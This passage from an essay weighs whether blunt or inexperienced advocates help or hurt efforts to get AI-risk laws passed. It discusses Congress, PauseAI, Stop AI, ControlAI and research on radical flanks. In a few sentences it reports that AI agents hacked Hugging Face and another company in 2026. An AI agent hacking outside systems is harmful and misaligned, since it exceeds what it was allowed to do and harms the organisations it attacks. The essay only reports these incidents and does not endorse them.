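Akash's 2023 meetings with congressional staffers are a better example of what a beginner can do. They produced some curiosity and a few useful contacts, with no sign of the harm people had warned Akash about.

Akash had not emphasised loss of control in those meetings, but became blunter with experience, focusing more on explaining sudden jumps in AI ability and the automation of AI research. Akash also thought there was more interest in those subjects than before.

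A reader who tried AI policy work in Washington in 2018 was less encouraging. They found that they lacked the social skills for it, and thought many others in the field did too. They advised newcomers to visit before moving there and let people who know the city judge whether they are suited to the work. Such a visit would cost a funder very little.

### Greg Casar, Nate Soares and a very blunt book

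In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and that governments should stop its development worldwide. Neither man had a background in politics. According to thezvi, the book convinced Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, that AI could end humanity.

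That paraphrase comes from a writer who admires Yudkowsky's approach, so it is weaker evidence than Casar's own words would be. Casar's public statements are consistent with the claim but don't prove it. In WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), he calls superintelligence "an AI superweapon" and compares the contest with China to a race with a cliff just beyond the finish line.

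Events may explain when Greg Casar acted. His House office's *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026) is dated 10 August, less than three weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. The letter it announces also raises the loss of millions of jobs, a more familiar concern for a progressive. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, followed on 3 September, several days before Jacob Coxon's resignation alarmed Congress, so the resignation can't have prompted the bill.

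The book could explain Casar's proposal better than Lieu's. Lieu wanted a power to shut AI systems down, while Casar wanted to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a regulator had written safety rules. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, the bill's definition includes any AI able to "destroy or disempower humanity". In 2023, a question about Yudkowsky's article calling for a halt drew laughter in the White House briefing room.

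The bill is unlikely to pass. That September, Trump told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence, and two sponsors from the American left won't help advocates win Republican support. The bill is evidence that the book persuaded one legislator, but not that it made a law more likely.

Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, also held up the book at a hearing and recommended it. He had given a speech on the dangers of superintelligence in 2007, so he was probably using the book to support a view he already held.

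In autumn 2026 Soares went to Washington to meet one representative, and others joined them. He told *Intelligencer*, in a passage that thezvi quotes, that about six members came through the room "frantically asking a bunch of questions", including how much time was left. Soares said he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention and that this seemed to be the first time they were asking such questions. His bluntness clearly hadn't made him unwelcome. But he had been making the same argument for years, so the argument alone can't explain why so many members came.

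### The radical flank effect

Even if blunt advocates persuade few people themselves, they might help advocates who are more moderate. The radical flank effect is the effect, good or bad, that a movement's extreme wing has on support for its moderate wing. A staffer who has just heard a demand to shut down every large data centre might find a proposal for incident reporting reasonable by comparison, or might decide that everyone worried about AI is unreasonable.

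Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) tested these possibilities in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. They ran two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement. The researchers kept the moderate group's description the same but varied whether the second group had extreme aims and whether it used extreme tactics, such as property destruction or violence.

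Extreme tactics raised support for the moderate group, while extreme aims made little difference. Participants identified more with the moderates because they looked less radical beside people who broke things. But in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protests reduced support for the movement that carried them out, even among people who sympathised with its cause.

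A British study of a real protest found a similar benefit for moderates. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became somewhat more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. But the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to hear about the protest, and other events that week may have affected the results.

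Nobody seems to have published the same kind of experiment about AI groups. If the results carry over to AI, they don't support the common argument that people like Yudkowsky make moderates look reasonable. He has extreme aims but uses lawful tactics, a combination that did little for moderates in the experiments. By the same reasoning, he probably doesn't hurt them much either, which weakens the case for asking blunt advocates to keep quiet.

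Congressional staffers may react differently, however. The participants read clear descriptions of two separate groups, whereas a busy staffer may see only "AI safety people". A staffer who can't tell the groups apart has no moderate group to compare with the extreme one, and the research on shared labels described earlier found that distrust spread between people with the same label.

### PauseAI and Stop AI

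PauseAI's aims are about as extreme as Yudkowsky's, but its methods are conventional. Its best-documented success with legislators came in August 2025, when PauseAI UK published a letter from 60 British parliamentarians to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The signatories accused the company of breaking international safety pledges by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without details of its safety testing. PauseAI's volunteers had emailed their own MPs asking them to sign.

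This is good evidence that amateurs can get results, though the choice of subject probably helped. Politicians could check when the model came out and what the company had published, and they could sign without supporting a pause. At least two of the signatories, Beeban Kidron and Des Browne, also support ControlAI's statement. The two campaigns may have partly recruited the same sympathetic people, and adding their totals would exaggerate how many politicians they have persuaded.

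Stop AI, a small group in the San Francisco area, has used more disruptive tactics, including blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices. In November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors after learning that someone formerly associated with the group might want to harm employees. Stop AI said that one of its founders had assaulted another member, and that his statements made other members fear he would get a weapon and use it against people at AI companies. The group said it had expelled him, warned the police and the companies, and remained committed to nonviolence. There is no public evidence that he attacked anyone at an AI company.

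The scare gave opponents something to use against the movement, but there is no public sign that it led any legislator or staffer to cancel a meeting or drop a bill. Inexperience is also a poor explanation for the scare, because training in lobbying doesn't prevent threats of violence. More established organisations may be better at noticing when a member is becoming dangerous, though Stop AI's members did report him.

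The radical flank experiments don't justify tolerating violence. Violence harms its victims, and the experiments don't show how Congress would treat a movement after a real attack. They measured only what people thought after reading a short description of an imaginary group.

### Whether extinction stories distract people from present harms

Deborah Raji and other critics say that blunt warnings do damage even when they succeed, because attention to extinction comes at the expense of people AI is already harming. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested a version of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments, 10,800 people in Britain and the United States read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits.

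Headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe whichever headlines they read. The samples were large and the researchers had registered their plans in advance, so this is strong evidence against the idea that the public can worry about only one AI risk at a time.

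It doesn't answer Raji's objection about Congress. A person can worry about extinction without worrying less about other harms, but a committee that spends a day on extinction has one day less for privacy. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, not to years of news coverage. Still, advocates no longer have to concede that everyone they alarm about extinction will become less concerned about discrimination.

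### The cost of waiting for better advocates

Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy argued in 2025 that the field was losing more by waiting for ideal advocates than it would lose through beginners' mistakes. Because politicians meet difficult people all the time, he thought a visit would do more harm than staying at home only if the visitor was remarkably rude, for example by repeatedly interrupting staffers or calling supporters of AI idiots. He worried more about advocates sounding partisan, but thought an average of four hours' training per person would deal with this, largely by teaching them not to compare AI to global warming and Covid.

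He added that beginners can't become good at politics by writing papers and have little time to learn. He estimated that a bill that already had massive support in May 2025 might produce working rules by October 2027. If advocates first had to build that support, companies might not change their behaviour until 2030, when it could be too late.

Green-Lowe also valued a life at $1 million, which makes a 0.1 percent chance of preventing a billion deaths worth $1 trillion. He estimated that complying with his proposed law would cost the industry about $1 billion a year. This comparison doesn't show that beginners should lobby, because high stakes multiply the harm from a bad advocate as much as the benefit from a good one. Whether they should depends on whether a typical beginner makes a good law more or less likely.

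Funders have said little in public about Green-Lowe's argument, but they could reply that nobody was sure which laws to ask for. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wrote in 2021 that there was no consensus on how best to respond to advanced AI, and even in 2023 he only tentatively favoured some policies. Funders could also argue, as the policy analyst Anton Leicht has, that a failed campaign does lasting damage. If even California rejects a modest safety bill, politicians elsewhere may conclude that the case for it was weak.

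The second reply looks weaker now. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom commissioned the report that led to SB 53, so a narrower law followed the failed bill within a year. Green-Lowe also doubted that waiting would avoid opposition, since four technology companies alone employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, and at least one of those lobbyists would notice any serious bill.

The first reply is stronger, because a well-trained advocate for a bad law does more harm than a clumsy one. But it is a reason to be careful about which policies to support, and has little bearing on who should explain the danger. If four hours of training prevents the worst mistakes, as Green-Lowe's own estimate suggests, funders could require it as a compromise between sending untrained beginners now and waiting several years for veterans.

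### Skill, preparation or the events of 2026

Events explain the scenes in Washington in autumn 2026 better than anything advocates did. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* describes how several setbacks had put many of the same advocates on the defensive by late 2025. One was OpenAI's disappointing release of GPT-5 that August, after which David Sacks declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". The advocates' case had changed little by September 2026, but AI agents had since hacked a company and insiders were resigning. The pollster David Shor, whom thezvi quotes, found that the issue's importance to voters rose as much in one week as in the whole year before, though it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues.

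Some members of Congress were already worried, so advocates had a partly receptive audience. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Representative Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, telling Mark Beall at a 2025 hearing that superintelligence was among the largest existential threats. AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (April 2026) quotes Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asking whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". That was before the July hack, but shortly after Anthropic had announced a model with alarming hacking abilities.

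The insiders' warnings also suggest that bluntness can work. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, attributes the alarm in September to people at Anthropic who said that AI could end humanity. The best known, Coxon, was not a lobbyist, yet he got Congress's attention faster than any professional campaign had. However, his job at Anthropic gave him a standing that a volunteer can't acquire through training. Attention also doesn't guarantee action. NEPM's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reports that most members were about to leave town until after the election, and that Speaker Mike Johnson wanted companies to slow themselves down if they thought it necessary.

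ControlAI's record is the best evidence that preparation matters, because it had collected its 125 signatures before the July incidents, partly during the months when the mood had turned against such warnings. García Martínez describes a method that other beginners could copy:

- Keep about 80 percent of the pitch the same each time, and use the rest to try new arguments.
- Try new arguments on staffers first, because they ask more questions and say what they don't understand.
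- Replace technical terms with explanations short enough for a politician to repeat to constituents.
- Look up the politician's past speeches, and make one clear request.

None of this requires political connections, but it takes many repetitions, which a volunteer with one meeting a year won't get. Practice meetings could partly make up for this. García Martínez may also simply be good at the job, and nobody has compared trained newcomers with untrained ones. lgonza plans to study how volunteers and other organisations do with ControlAI's method, which would help show whether it works without ControlAI's staff.

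It is also unclear how long the support will last. In a discussion of *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, one commenter suggested that campaigns aimed at people who know little about AI may lose them as they learn more. Senator Todd Young similarly said his colleagues had become more comfortable by 2024. García Martínez estimated that 80 to 85 percent of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. ControlAI could test the commenter's theory by asking its earliest signatories whether they would still sign.
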